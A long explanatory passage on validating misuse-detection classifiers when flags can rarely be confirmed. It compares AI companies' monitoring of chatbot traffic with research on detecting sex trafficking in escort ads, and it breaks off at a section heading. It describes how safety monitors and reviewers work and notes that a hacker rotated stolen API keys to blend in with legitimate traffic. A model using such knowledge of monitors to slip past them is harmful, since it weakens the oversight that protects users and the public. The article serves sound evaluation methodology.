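# How to evaluate misuse-detection classifiers when true positives can rarely be verified

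## What misuse classifiers do and why their hits are hard to check

A misuse classifier is a model that scores accounts or content for signs of prohibited use. Companies that offer AI chatbots run these classifiers on user traffic to find fraud, hacking, sexual material involving children, planned violence and other things their terms forbid. The company picks a threshold, and the classifier flags anything that scores above it. A flag can lead to anything from no action to a closed account or a report to the police.

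Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for all kinds of breaches of its terms, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. It also sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the same six months, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

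A company seldom learns whether a person it flagged was doing what they were flagged for. Researchers who try to detect sex trafficking in online escort advertisements have had the same problem for over a decade. Anyone who has to validate a misuse classifier, or judge someone else's validation, faces many of the same difficulties.

### From monitored item to action

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describe broadly similar systems. They start by monitoring prompts, replies, uploaded files and the account's behaviour over time. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, either prompted or specially trained for the job, and several can run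 at once, each looking for one type of harm.

Scoring one message at a time misses some kinds of misuse. The same request to click a button on a website could come from a developer testing an interface or from someone running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic handles this. A language model condenses each exchange into a summary of a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). It then summarises those summaries, usually for a single user, and assigns the overall pattern to a tier of harm. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide which accounts a person should look at.

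A classifier's score must lead to a decision. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older page, mentions rules and thresholds that trigger automated actions and human reviews. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case on for closer review. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

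If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions during the conversation to steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer. It can also warn the user, or suspend or terminate the account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists similar actions and adds limits on sharing content. Users of both companies' products can appeal.

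Most cases go no further than that. OpenAI investigates only a limited subset in depth, and it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to compare that figure with.

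The rules for child sexual abuse material are stricter. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) commits the company to reporting every instance to NCMEC and banning the account immediately. Some flags in this area are also the easiest to check. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for material that was not yet in any database. A hash match relies on a judgment someone has already made about that file. A classifier hit on a new image starts as an estimate, but a trained person can often settle it by looking, because the image is itself the offence. Reviewers have no equally direct way to check flags for fraud or planned violence.

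### Counting right and wrong flags

Whether a flag is correct depends on the target, the exact condition the flag should indicate. The target could be a breach of the company's policy, an intention to do harm, or harm actually done, and people disagree about which to use. A flagged item is a true positive if it meets the stated target and a false positive if it doesn't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company monitors 100,000 accounts and that 100 of them belong to people committing fraud.

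| | Real cases | Innocent accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 400 | 480 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 99,500 | 99,520 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Base rate is the share of all monitored items that are real cases: 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%.
- Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- False-positive rate is the share of innocent items that the classifier flags: 400 of 99,900, or about 0.4%.
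- Precision is the share of flags that are real cases: 80 of 480, or about 17%.

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that the classifier flags. It is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. Here the classifier flags only 0.4% of innocent accounts, but five flags in six are wrong because innocent accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by about a thousand to one.

A company running this classifier would not have all the numbers in the table's middle columns. It would know that it had flagged 480 accounts and left 99,520 alone, but not how many in each group were fraudulent. Human reviewers can fill in part of the row for flagged accounts, to the extent that they can recognize fraud by reading. The row for unflagged accounts stays mostly blank. Sumers and colleagues write that having people read unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at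 the scale of modern AI services, and OpenAI states that its experts review possible child abuse only when a classifier has flagged it.

### Why confirmation is rare

Reading a conversation is often enough for a reviewer to establish a breach of policy, but it may not show what the user meant or went on to do. In the checks that Sumers and colleagues ran, Anthropic staff compared machine-written summaries with the original conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm. This establishes that the summaries are faithful. The team then measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against human reviewers' judgments. If a reviewer mistakes a click farm for a software test, those measurements will include the same mistake.

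Better evidence of misuse usually lies outside the platform where it was flagged. OpenAI observed in its February 2026 threat report that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that an operator may use different AI models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) illustrates the work involved in finding this evidence. Investigators began with AI-generated social media posts and eventually found a supposed think tank, whose website carried copied and misattributed academic work, and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. Much of what made the case convincing was outside ChatGPT, and no company could investigate every flag this way.

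Offenders also disguise their activity as other people's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks while using stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software call the model. The hacker rotated the keys so that the malicious traffic blended in with the legitimate owners' traffic. A classifier that flagged one of those accounts would correctly detect misuse, but the customer would not be the person responsible. Anthropic also cautions that its published cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so we could infer little about ordinary flags from a high confirmation rate among them.

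Victims could supply the missing evidence, but many never report what happened, and those who do can rarely connect it to an AI company. Anthropic also found a network of fake dating apps, for example, and someone who loses money on one has no way to know which model the fraudsters used.

Banning a flagged user also makes the flag harder to check, because the company can no longer observe what the user does. The ban may prevent the harm that would have confirmed the flag, or the user may carry on where the company can't see.

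The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is a rare case where the outcome became known. On February 10, 2026, the shooter killed eight people and then herself (CP24, 2026). OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), told the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account the year before. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it in June 2025 for violating the usage policy. OpenAI did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The shooter had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

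Whether that flag was a true positive depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. It was a true positive for a policy violation on the day of the ban, but OpenAI's reviewers in effect treated it as a false positive for imminent violence. O'Leary also wrote that under the company's revised criteria it would now refer the same account to the police, so the account's classification changed although the conversations on it did not. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is true, the decision not to refer the account is a poor guide to what the reviewers believed. These details are known only because eight people died, and for most banned accounts no later event will show whether the company judged the risk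 correctly.

Police referrals should be the best way to check a classifier's hits, since investigators can search a house or interview a suspect. So far, the public has seen little of what they find. OpenAI's announcement of its 200-odd referrals gave no breakdown by outcome, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, with "relevant data", in early 2027. The report would be more useful if it included how many referrals the police could substantiate.

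### Trafficking advertisements

Sex workers use online advertisements to find clients, and Buonaguidi (2025), in *Between Opportunities, Anti-Trafficking, and Techno-Solutionist Pushes*, calls these ads crucial to their professional lives. A typical escort ad gives a name or alias, an age, a location, prices and a phone number, with photographs and a few lines of text. Some ads, however, offer victims of sex trafficking, which in US law broadly means commercial sex that involves a minor or that somebody brings about through force, fraud or coercion. The systematic review *Sex Trafficking and Technology* found that the victim or a friend, rather than the trafficker, may post the ad, and that the actual prevalence of online-facilitated trafficking remains unknown.

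Police have searched escort ads for years to identify victims and to choose targets for sting operations against buyers, as Police Chief Magazine's *Debunking Conventional Wisdom* describes. One of their sources was Backpage, a classified advertising site that the US government shut down in 2018. That year Congress also passed FOSTA-SESTA, a pair of laws against online sex trafficking. Some advertising now runs on regional sites hosted offshore. According to the US National Institute of Justice, law enforcement officials told researchers that trafficking had been much easier to identify while Backpage was running.

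There are many ads and few investigators, so researchers have looked for ways to sort the ads automatically. Some count indicators, features of an ad that they believe suggest trafficking. If several women's ads share a phone number, one person may be controlling them all. Text that uses "we" or "she" where a reader would expect "I" may come from a third party. A woman who receives clients but never visits them may be unable to leave. These researchers treat ads with more indicators as more suspicious.

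All of these also have ordinary explanations. Friends share a phone, agencies advertise on behalf of many workers, and a woman who works alone may feel safer on her own premises. Ibanez and Gazan checked Backpage's escort ads in Hawaii against seven indicators and found at least one in 82% of the ads. It would be rash to read that as a trafficking rate, and treating every flagged ad as a lead would hardly narrow the search.

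Other researchers train a machine learning algorithm on labeled ads. The algorithm fits a statistical pattern linking the ads' features to their labels, then scores unlabeled ads. The labels are usually proxy labels, which are observable stand-ins for the target. In some studies, anti-trafficking experts marked each ad as being of interest or not. In others, researchers used shared phone numbers or email addresses to link ads to a common author. Neither kind of label establishes that anyone was exploited, and researchers disagree about how useful such labels are.

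Work on ads is part of a wider literature that applies analytical methods to human trafficking. A systematic review led by Dimas (2022) classified 142 studies in that literature. Researchers who worked on ads lacked a database of ads from people known to have been exploited to test their methods on. The main exception is *Improving Sex Trafficking Victim Identification*, in which Lugo-Graulich, Meyer and colleagues assembled 1,263 ads with known case outcomes.

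### How far the comparison holds

Trafficking researchers want to detect coercion and AI companies usually want to detect intent, but the text they examine does not directly show either one. Both are looking for rare cases in a large, mostly innocent population, and nobody in either field knows exactly how rare those cases are. Some innocent people also closely resemble offenders, such as an independent sex worker who shares a phone with a friend, a security tester who asks Claude about malware, or a novelist who plots a fictional murder with ChatGPT.

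The two cases also differ, and several of the differences favour the company. It has far more evidence, since a researcher may have one short ad, much of it possibly untrue, whereas OpenAI's reviewers can read the whole conversation and the account's history. A company also writes its own rules. A careful reader with the full transcript can often tell whether a user broke them, so the company can measure its precision at detecting policy breaches reasonably well. Nobody can do the same for trafficking, because legislators define it and the ad doesn't contain the facts that decide it. The company loses this advantage when it claims that its flags identify criminals or prevent attacks.

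Companies can also act on a flag immediately, by steering an answer or closing an account, while a researcher can only pass a lead to the police. Acting immediately helps safety, but it makes the flag harder to check because it changes the outcome that would have tested it. A mistaken flag on a chatbot account puts a supposed offender at risk, whereas one on an escort ad first affects the woman in the ad, whom the search is meant to protect. She may be a victim, or an independent worker who wants nothing to do with the police.

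The trafficking researchers have one advantage because escort ads are public. Anyone can sample the ads a classifier did not flag, and a rival team can collect the same ads and repeat the analysis. Conversations with Claude or ChatGPT are private, for good reason, so outsiders who want to judge the classifiers that monitor them depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

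## Choosing what counts as a true positive and testing the labels that stand in for it

Before anyone can check a flag, someone has to decide whether a true positive means a broken rule, an intention to do harm, or harm done.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a script that tries a list of leaked usernames and passwords on a company's login page. Criminals use such scripts to break into accounts. Security firms also use them, with the client's permission, to find employees who have reused a stolen password. Suppose too that the chatbot's policy forbids the request unless the user shows permission, and that this user showed none. The classifier flags the conversation. Whether it was right depends on the target and on facts that the conversation may not contain:

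| Who sent the request | Breaks the rule | Intends harm | Harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester with a contract, whose test goes smoothly | Yes | No | No |
| Tester with a contract, whose script locks hospital staff out of their accounts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fraudster whom the login page blocks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fraudster who empties several accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four conversations could be identical, word for word.

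A classifier's precision can vary widely depending on what counts as a true positive. If it flags 100 items, of which 90 break a rule, 30 come from users who intend harm, and 5 lead to harm, its precision is 90%, 30% or 5%, depending on the target. A company that publishes the first number without naming the target may lead readers to think that 90% of the flagged items came from users who intended harm.

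It seems sensible to choose what counts as a true positive based on the action that follows. A breach of the rules is enough if the company only steers the chatbot's answer. A company that reports a user to the police is making a claim about the user's intent, and perhaps about how soon the user will act. Using the same definition for both actions will make one of them hard to defend.

The written target should also state the unit being judged, such as the account or its owner, because an account can be misused while its owner is innocent, as with the stolen API keys Anthropic described. It should be dated, because a company may change its criteria, as OpenAI did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If the target is harm, it also needs a time limit, because a fraudster might wait a year before using the script.

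### The target in trafficking research

Trafficking researchers can start from the legal definition. *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025) uses that definition's test of force, fraud or coercion.

That test concerns how a person came to be selling sex, but an ad shows only the offer. For a minor, the deciding fact is age, and a trafficker has good reason to lie about it.

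Researchers also differ on what they count as trafficking. Trafficking includes forced labour, forced begging and forced crime, but the American AI tools that *Using US Artificial Intelligence to Fight Human Trafficking in Europe* examines deal only with the federal offence of sex trafficking. *Weak Supervision for Real World Graphs* (2025) describes a system that sorts groups of escort ads into trafficking, spam and independent escorts. Agencies also post escort ads, and it is unclear which category would fit an agency that advertises several consenting adults.

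Part of the disagreement is political, as sex workers and some researchers object that anti-trafficking efforts treat sex work and trafficking as the same thing. Holt, Kenway and Berry, in *Sex Workers As Collateral Damage, Once Again*, criticise the British Sex Trafficking Identification Matrix. They object to seeing trafficked people as mere victims of crime, since this ignores the social and economic circumstances that lead people into such situations, often "in a voluntary and conscious way". Buonaguidi rejects the idea that anyone can identify victims simply by applying algorithms. If one labeller thinks selling sex is always exploitation and another doesn't, they will label the same ad differently, even though both have read it correctly.

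Exploitation is also a matter of degree. In *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment*, Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied job ads that had led people into forced labour. The signs of forced labour were threats, restricted movement, debt bondage and withheld wages. A worker might owe a recruiter two weeks' or five years' pay, and an employer might withhold wages once or every month. A woman may have agreed to sell sex but not to the share her manager takes. A yes/no label needs a cutoff, and researchers who don't state one leave the choice to the labellers.

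### Expert ratings

The most obvious substitute for a confirmed case is a specialist's opinion. Alvari, Shakarian and Snyder (2016), in *A Non-Parametric Learning Approach to Identify Online Human Trafficking*, collected about 20,000 Backpage ads and kept 999 that had at least one of 15 suspicious features, such as third-person language or a body weight below 110 pounds. They asked a trafficking survivor and a police officer who specialised in trafficking to label 150 of these ads.

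Of the 150 ads, the officer marked 38 as trafficking and the survivor marked 139. They agreed on 35 ads (23%), 31 as trafficking and 4 as not trafficking.

Two people who marked ads at these rates without reading them would agree on about 29%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by comparing observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.233 − 0.289) / (1 − 0.289) ≈ −0.08

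A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so these two experts agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. The survivor flagged 82% of the ads that the officer considered trafficking and 96% of the ads that the officer did not.

Alvari and colleagues nevertheless called the 31 shared ads "confirmed positive samples". Random marking at the same rates would have produced about 35.

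They used the labels to train an algorithm, which labeled 145 of the remaining ads as positive. The experts approved 134 of these, so Alvari and colleagues reported a precision of 92%. But the survivor had already marked 93% of the original sample as trafficking. If the survivor's approval was enough to confirm an ad, an algorithm that picked ads at random would have scored about as well. If both experts had to approve, 92% would be a large improvement on the 21% of the original sample that both had marked. Alvari and colleagues do not say which rule they used.

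Alvari, Shakarian and Snyder's next study, *Semi-Supervised Learning for Detecting Human Trafficking* (2017), relied on a single police expert "in order to reduce the inconsistency". Using one rater leaves no disagreement to report and no way to find out how much another expert would have disagreed.

The label also changed, and the officer now sorted 200 ads by whether they were of interest to law enforcement, picking 70. After training, the same officer checked 100 ads that the new algorithm had marked positive and 100 that it had marked negative. All of the first group were of interest, as were two of the second. If the officer didn't know which group each ad came from, this is a very good result for predicting what this officer would want to look at. It is much weaker evidence that the tool detects trafficking, which the title refers to, because an officer can be right to take an interest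 in an ad that turns out to be innocent.

The largest set of expert ratings is Trafficking-10k, from *Combating Human Trafficking with Deep Multimodal Models* (Tong, Jones and colleagues, 2017). Three annotators rated more than 10,000 ads between them, drawn from a random sample of escort ads in the United States and Canada. Two had over five years' experience with trafficking and the third had over one. For each ad they answered "In your opinion, would you consider this advertisement suspicious of human trafficking?" on a seven-step scale from "Certainly no" to "Certainly yes". The scale measures the annotator's confidence, not the severity of any exploitation. The ratings produced 3,257 suspected ads and 6,992 others.

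Tong and colleagues had all three annotators rate the same 1,000 ads. Pairs of annotators agreed 83% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62. As with kappa, an alpha of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. One police officer then rated 500 of the ads and another rated 100. The officers agreed with the annotators only 62% of the time, with an alpha of 0.42.

Tong and colleagues consider the gap reasonable because the officers knew only local ads, while the annotators had seen cases from across the country. They may be right, but this assumes that the officers were the ones who were wrong, and there were no confirmed cases to check that against.

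The meaning of these ratings changed as researchers reused them, even though nobody had collected new evidence about the ads. The annotators were asked about suspicion, but Tong and colleagues' own introduction describes the labels as likelihoods that traffickers had posted the ads. *Sex Trafficking Detection with Ordinal Regression Neural Networks* (2019) describes a scale from very unlikely to very likely "to come from traffickers".

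There is some reason to think the difference is large. Rodriguez Perez (2023), in *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace*, cites an estimate that 5.5% of escort ads involve trafficking. The Trafficking-10k annotators suspected it in 32% of the ads they labeled. If the estimate held for those ads, at most 17% of their suspicions would have been correct. The estimate could be badly wrong. Still, one of the models that Tong and colleagues tested reached a precision of 80.7% at predicting the annotators' suspicions, and its precision at finding trafficking could have been far lower.

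### Why agreement is not accuracy

Raters can agree because they make the same mistake, so the agreement that researchers often report as evidence of good labels doesn't prove the labels are correct. If two reviewers learned on the same training course that a phone number shared between ads means trafficking, they will both label every ad with a shared number as trafficking, including those posted by friends who share a phone.

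Disagreement is more informative. When two people give different answers to a yes/no question, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on a share *d* of the items, their average error rate is at least *d*/2. This puts a ceiling on their accuracy:

- The officer and the survivor disagreed on 77% of ads, so their average accuracy was at most 62%.
- The Trafficking-10k annotators and the police disagreed on 38%, so their average accuracy was at most 81%.
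- The annotators disagreed among themselves on 17%, so their average accuracy was at most 91.5%.

The agreement rate sets no useful floor on average accuracy to go with this ceiling. Two annotators who agree on 83% of ads could both be wrong about all of those ads, which would make their average accuracy 8.5%. That is implausible, but only outside evidence can rule it out.

Assuming that raters make their mistakes independently gives a higher estimate of their accuracy. If each is right with probability *a*, they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², so 83% agreement implies that each is right about 91% of the time. I would not rely on this estimate for ads, because the raters read the same few lines of text and probably learned from similar cases.

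Agreement is still worth measuring because it is easy to measure, and low agreement is a sign that the question is vague or that the ads contain too little information to answer it. But correcting a precision estimate for reviewers' mistakes requires knowing how often the reviewers are wrong, which can't be determined from agreement alone.

### Shared phone numbers

Checking whether two ads list the same phone number doesn't require an opinion, but it is harder for researchers to know what to infer from a match.

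The most modest inference is that the same person or group posted both ads. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) uses phone numbers to label ads as coming from the same vendor. A shared phone number is good evidence for that, but only 37% of the Backpage ads in the study contained such identifiers, and advertisers who leave out their number may well write differently from those who include it.

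*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) matches the phone numbers of massage businesses with those on a site for sex ads, and treats a match as "ground truth" of illicit activity by the business. This produced 18,903 weekly observations of businesses with an active ad. A match is fairly strong evidence that a business sells sex, but it gives no information about whether anyone there works under coercion.

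A shared phone number is even weaker evidence of trafficking. *Identifying human trafficking indicators in the UK online sex market* (Giommoni and Ikwu, 2021) found 140 sex workers who shared 30 phone numbers. Half of the numbers connected two people each, and two numbers connected 15 people each. A number shared by 15 people probably deserves a closer look, but an escort agency would produce the same pattern. Giommoni and Ikwu therefore decline to call a shared number a "hard identifier" of exploitation.

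Other researchers build more complicated rules from the same material. Rivas, Cerny and colleagues (2024), in *On the Challenges of Creating Datasets for Analyzing Commercial Sex Advertisements*, removed duplicates from five million ads, which left about 516,000. They linked ads that shared a phone number or social media handle, then labelled ads for trafficking risk using rules about the number of different identifiers and locations more than 300 miles apart.

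Some studies treat one number on many ads as a warning sign, while this one treats many numbers in one linked group that way. Both rules could be right, but neither should be accepted as the truth without a test. Rivas and colleagues print two linked ads as an example, and both sell videos and online chat but refuse in-person meetings. The researchers acknowledge that their labelling is susceptible to bias.

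### Counting indicators

A single indicator is weak evidence, so some researchers combine several. Giommoni and Ikwu collected 17,362 ads from the largest British site for sex work, all for women who offered to meet clients in person. They checked each ad for ten indicators, eight of them adapted from a list by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), and found no ad with five or more.

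This looks like a sharp contrast with the 82% of Hawaii ads that had at least one. But the two figures use different cutoffs. Ibanez and Suthers (2014), in *Detection of Domestic Human Trafficking Indicators and Movement Trends*, also counted the Hawaii ads with four or more indicators, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

| | Hawaii | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Ads | 1,436 | 17,362 |
| Indicators on the list | 7 | 10 |
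| Ads with at least one | 82% | 81% |
| Ads with four or more | 15% | under 0.1% |

The two markets look the same by the loosest standard but differ by a factor of more than 200 by the stricter one. Giommoni and Ikwu warn that differences in data, method and indicators make the studies hard to compare. Neither row is an estimate of trafficking.

Most of the British 81% comes from one indicator, offers of violent or unprotected sex, including unprotected oral sex, which appeared in 70.6% of the ads. Clients pay more for unprotected sex, which gives independent workers a reason to offer it. The next most common indicator, receiving clients but never visiting them, appeared in 28%. Each of the other eight appeared in less than 4%.

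The British data also allow a simple test of whether the indicators occur together. Three of them are supposed to reveal that somebody else controls the woman in the ad: plural or third-person pronouns, a shared phone number, and text that closely resembles another ad. If all three detected control, they should often appear in the same ads. A shared number and similar text each appeared in roughly 1% of the ads, but only two or three ads had both.

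Giommoni and Ikwu are unusually frank about the limits of this kind of work, including their own. Their paper contains at least seven objections to it:

1. No combination of indicators proves trafficking, although several studies have titles that claim to detect it.
2. Researchers often choose indicators arbitrarily. Alvari and colleagues counted a link to another website as a sign of organised activity, on the strength of a source that relied on unspecified police guidance.
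3. Some indicators depend on the researcher's own judgment. One British study counted poor English without setting a standard for it.
4. The official lists rest mostly on expert opinion. They resemble each other partly because other organisations started from UNODC's list, so their agreement is not independent support.
5. The most telling signs never appear in an ad. UNODC lists more than 50 indicators, among them fear, isolation from family and a feeling of being unable to leave, and most of them were impossible to use.
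6. Ads can be untrue. A woman may charge a different price from the one in her ad, or refuse a service that it offers.
7. Indicators can point in the wrong direction. Independent workers travel to earn more, while a trafficker may keep someone in one place for a long time.

They still think that a count can help professionals decide which ads to examine first and could spare legitimate sex workers some unwanted attention from the police. This is a weaker claim than saying the count detects trafficking, but it is more plausible because a tool for setting priorities only has to do better than picking ads at random.

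But that also needs evidence. A cutoff of three indicators would leave about 250 of the British ads, few enough for investigators to review. Giommoni and Ikwu had no confirmed cases, so they couldn't test whether those 250 ads contain more trafficking than any other 250. Lugo-Graulich and colleagues, who did have case outcomes, found that common indicators "do not necessarily predict trafficking".

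### Checking one proxy against another

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *The Trafficker's Pitch*, tried to check a phone-number label with indicators. They wanted to find traffickers earlier, through the job ads that recruit victims. They collected ads mainly from Chinese- and Russian-language job boards in the United States and searched Google for the phone numbers. They labelled an ad "risky" if its number also appeared on an escort site, and "safe" otherwise. After expanding the risky group, they had 2,816 risky ads and 83,025 safe ones.

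They then had people check a sample of 420 ads for signs of trafficking recruitment, such as vague job descriptions, promises of high pay and requests to make contact off the platform. At least one sign appeared in 239 of the 250 risky ads (95.6%) and 9 of the 170 safe ads (5.3%).

This large difference shows that the label picks out a distinct type of job ad. If the phone matches were mostly accidents, such as numbers that had passed to a new owner, the two groups should have looked similar.

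It doesn't follow that the type is trafficking. The coders would have found indicators in 239 of the 250 risky ads whether 200 of those ads had led to somebody's exploitation or only 10, because they would have been reading the same ads. The check can connect the label to trafficking only if the indicators are already known to predict trafficking. Siraj and colleagues point out that earlier work on job ads relied on manual coding and frequency counts and did not test whether the indicators predicted anything.

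The label and the check also overlap somewhat. An ad can be labeled risky only if it lists a phone number, and Zhou and colleagues noticed that many safe ads list none and use more formal channels instead. Since a request for off-platform contact was one of the indicators, part of the gap may come from how they constructed the label. They also do not report whether the coders knew which ads were labeled risky.

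The type of job could explain much of the rest. Zhou and colleagues' trained classifier marked 9,558 of 16,041 massage ads as risky, but only 262 of 37,246 ads for clerical and office work. Even if every masseuse knew what the job involved, massage businesses that sell sex would have a reason to advertise on escort sites, and small businesses might write vaguer ads than large employers.

The indicators would also make a poor screen by themselves. If the sample is representative, they would appear in 5.3% of the safe ads, or about 4,400, and 95.6% of the risky ones, or about 2,700, so most of the ads with an indicator would be ones that Zhou and colleagues consider safe.

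Their final classifier reached 99% precision for risky ads, and they write that nearly all of its positives correspond to "true trafficking-related content". But the figure measures success at predicting phone matches. They are more careful in their limitations section, where they describe the predictions as indicators of potential risk, not confirmed cases.

### What AI companies use instead

AI companies have their own versions of these labels. The closest to an expert rating is a policy reviewer's judgment, which is a good label for whether a rule was broken. When the target is intent, the reviewer is in much the same position as the police officer reading an escort ad. It would help to ask reviewers about rule-breaking and intent separately, and to let them answer "cannot tell".

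Companies can also use a language model to label conversations, which is cheaper and lets them cover far more traffic. A model may apply a policy more consistently than tired reviewers, but consistent labels, like labels that reviewers agree on, can still be wrong. If the classifier and the labelling model come from the same family, they may well misclassify the same conversations, and those shared mistakes will count as successes in the test.

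Agreement with the phone label also depends on the model and prompt. Zhou and colleagues had several models sort job ads into safe and risky. The smallest model's answers matched the label on 12% of ads with only a basic instruction, and on 81% with rules and examples added. A larger model from the same family went from 27% to 42%. Better models would presumably classify the ads more accurately, but their scores wouldn't necessarily rise, because a model that correctly classified a harmless ad as safe would be marked wrong if the ad's phone number appeared on an escort site.

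One of the printed answers shows how easily a label can end up covering a different harm from the intended one. The model labelled an ad risky and mentioned recruitment for trafficking and forced labour, but the ad promotes a programme for making money online and promises up to $900 a day. It looks much more like an ordinary financial scam.

Past bans are probably the most tempting labels, because a large company has millions of them. A ban records what the company decided, whatever its reason at the time. Anthropic's total of bans covers every kind of breach, so "banned" would be useless as a label for fraud unless the company also recorded the reason. An older classifier will have prompted many of the bans, and a new one trained on them will learn to repeat the older one's mistakes. Any misuse that the older classifier missed will be labeled negative, so finding it will lower the new classifier's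 score.

Appeals correct some of these errors, but only for users who appeal. A company might also count an account as a true positive if it shares a payment card or a device with a banned account. These links are the equivalent of shared phone numbers, and they will produce innocent matches in families and small offices.

### Auditing a proxy label

Proxy labels can still be useful despite these problems, and they are often the only labels available. The following checks take little work compared with training a classifier, and most of them don't require confirmed cases.

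1. Write down the target and the proxy as separate sentences. "The user intends to commit fraud" and "a reviewer thought the conversation broke the fraud policy" are plainly different claims, and the gap between them is what the audit has to examine.
2. List the real cases that could never receive the label. A trafficker who leaves out the phone number is safe by definition under a phone-matching rule.
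3. List the innocent people who would receive it, such as escort agencies or security testers, and look for them among the positives. Finding many is a reason to change the rule before training anything.
4. Give a random sample from both groups to reviewers who don't know the labels. Let them answer "cannot tell", and report how often they do.
5. Make sure that the reviewers use evidence that played no part in creating the label. If a phone number determines the label, a question about contact details is not an independent check.
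6. Repeat the comparison among similar items. Zhou and colleagues could compare risky and safe massage ads that all list a phone number. If the gap in indicators nearly disappears, the label was mostly identifying massage ads.
7. Look for outside evidence on a small random sample, and count the unresolved cases separately instead of treating them as innocent.
8. Name every result after the proxy. "Precision of 92% against reviewers' judgments of policy breaches" is a claim that a company can support, and it leaves open how many of those users meant any harm.

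## Building a reference set from cases settled by outside evidence

To find out how often a proxy label is wrong, a researcher needs a reference set of cases that somebody has settled without using that label. The evidence for each case has to come from outside the item being classified. It could be a victim's statement to the police about an escort ad, or the bank records of someone defrauded by a chatbot user.

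### Working back from closed police cases

The Justice Research and Statistics Association, an American research organisation, used a federal grant to build a reference set of escort ads. *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (Lugo-Graulich, 2022) describes the process. The 1,263 ads in *Improving Sex Trafficking Victim Identification* are part of this set.

The team started from 114 closed cases rather than from ads. Agencies in California, Georgia, Texas and Nebraska provided the cases, which involved online escort ads and either trafficking or a related offence, such as promoting prostitution. Researchers read the police reports and interview transcripts and recorded whether the facts of each case met the federal definition of sex trafficking. They answered yes, no or, if the file didn't contain enough evidence, unknown.

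The National Institute of Justice's *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024) explains why they ignored the charges. Trafficking is hard to prove, so prosecutors often settle for a lesser charge, and police may arrest a woman for prostitution before they realise that she has a trafficker. In one Texas case, a man took everything a woman earned and was violent towards her. Police arrested him for trafficking, but he pleaded guilty to aggravated promotion of prostitution. In a California case with three victims, a gang member who enforced his rules with violence pleaded guilty to pimping and pandering. A reference set built from trafficking convictions would have left out both men or counted them as negatives.

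The other 204 cases rest on weaker evidence. They came from a collection by Greg DeAngelo, a researcher at Claremont Graduate School, who had relied on the prosecution's charges, and the team could not read the case files. The 256 ads from these cases were all for massage services, and the team analysed massage ads separately.

| | Trafficking | Not trafficking | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
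| Massage ads | 282 | 36 | 5 | 323 |
| Other escort ads | 964 | 108 | 191 | 1,263 |
| All ads | 1,246 (79%) | 144 (9%) | 196 (12%) | 1,586 |

This took three years and a grant of $597,532, or about $5,200 for each of the 114 case files. The files alone cost less, because the grant also paid for interviews and focus groups, but it didn't cover the investigations, which the police had already paid for. The team tried to recruit agencies in six more states and another Californian county, but privacy laws, other privacy concerns or a lack of staff time prevented them from taking part. Even where the files were open, some of the ads were gone. In Texas, the team could find ads for only 52 of the 67 cases that qualified.

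### Linking the ads to the cases

Case files often mention ads without including them, so the team searched archives of old ads for the phone numbers in each file. It gave every ad it found the same status as the case. This reintroduces a proxy, because the evidence settles what happened in the case but not who posted each ad.

The violent man in Texas also had two women working for him whom the researchers did not consider trafficked. The researchers could not tell the two women's ads from the victim's, so they counted all 46 ads in the case as trafficking.

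In the California case, a court sentenced the gang member in February 2018 to almost nine years in prison, but the ads linked to his case run until September 2019. An associate may have kept posting, or the phone number may have passed to a stranger.

### What predicted trafficking and what did not

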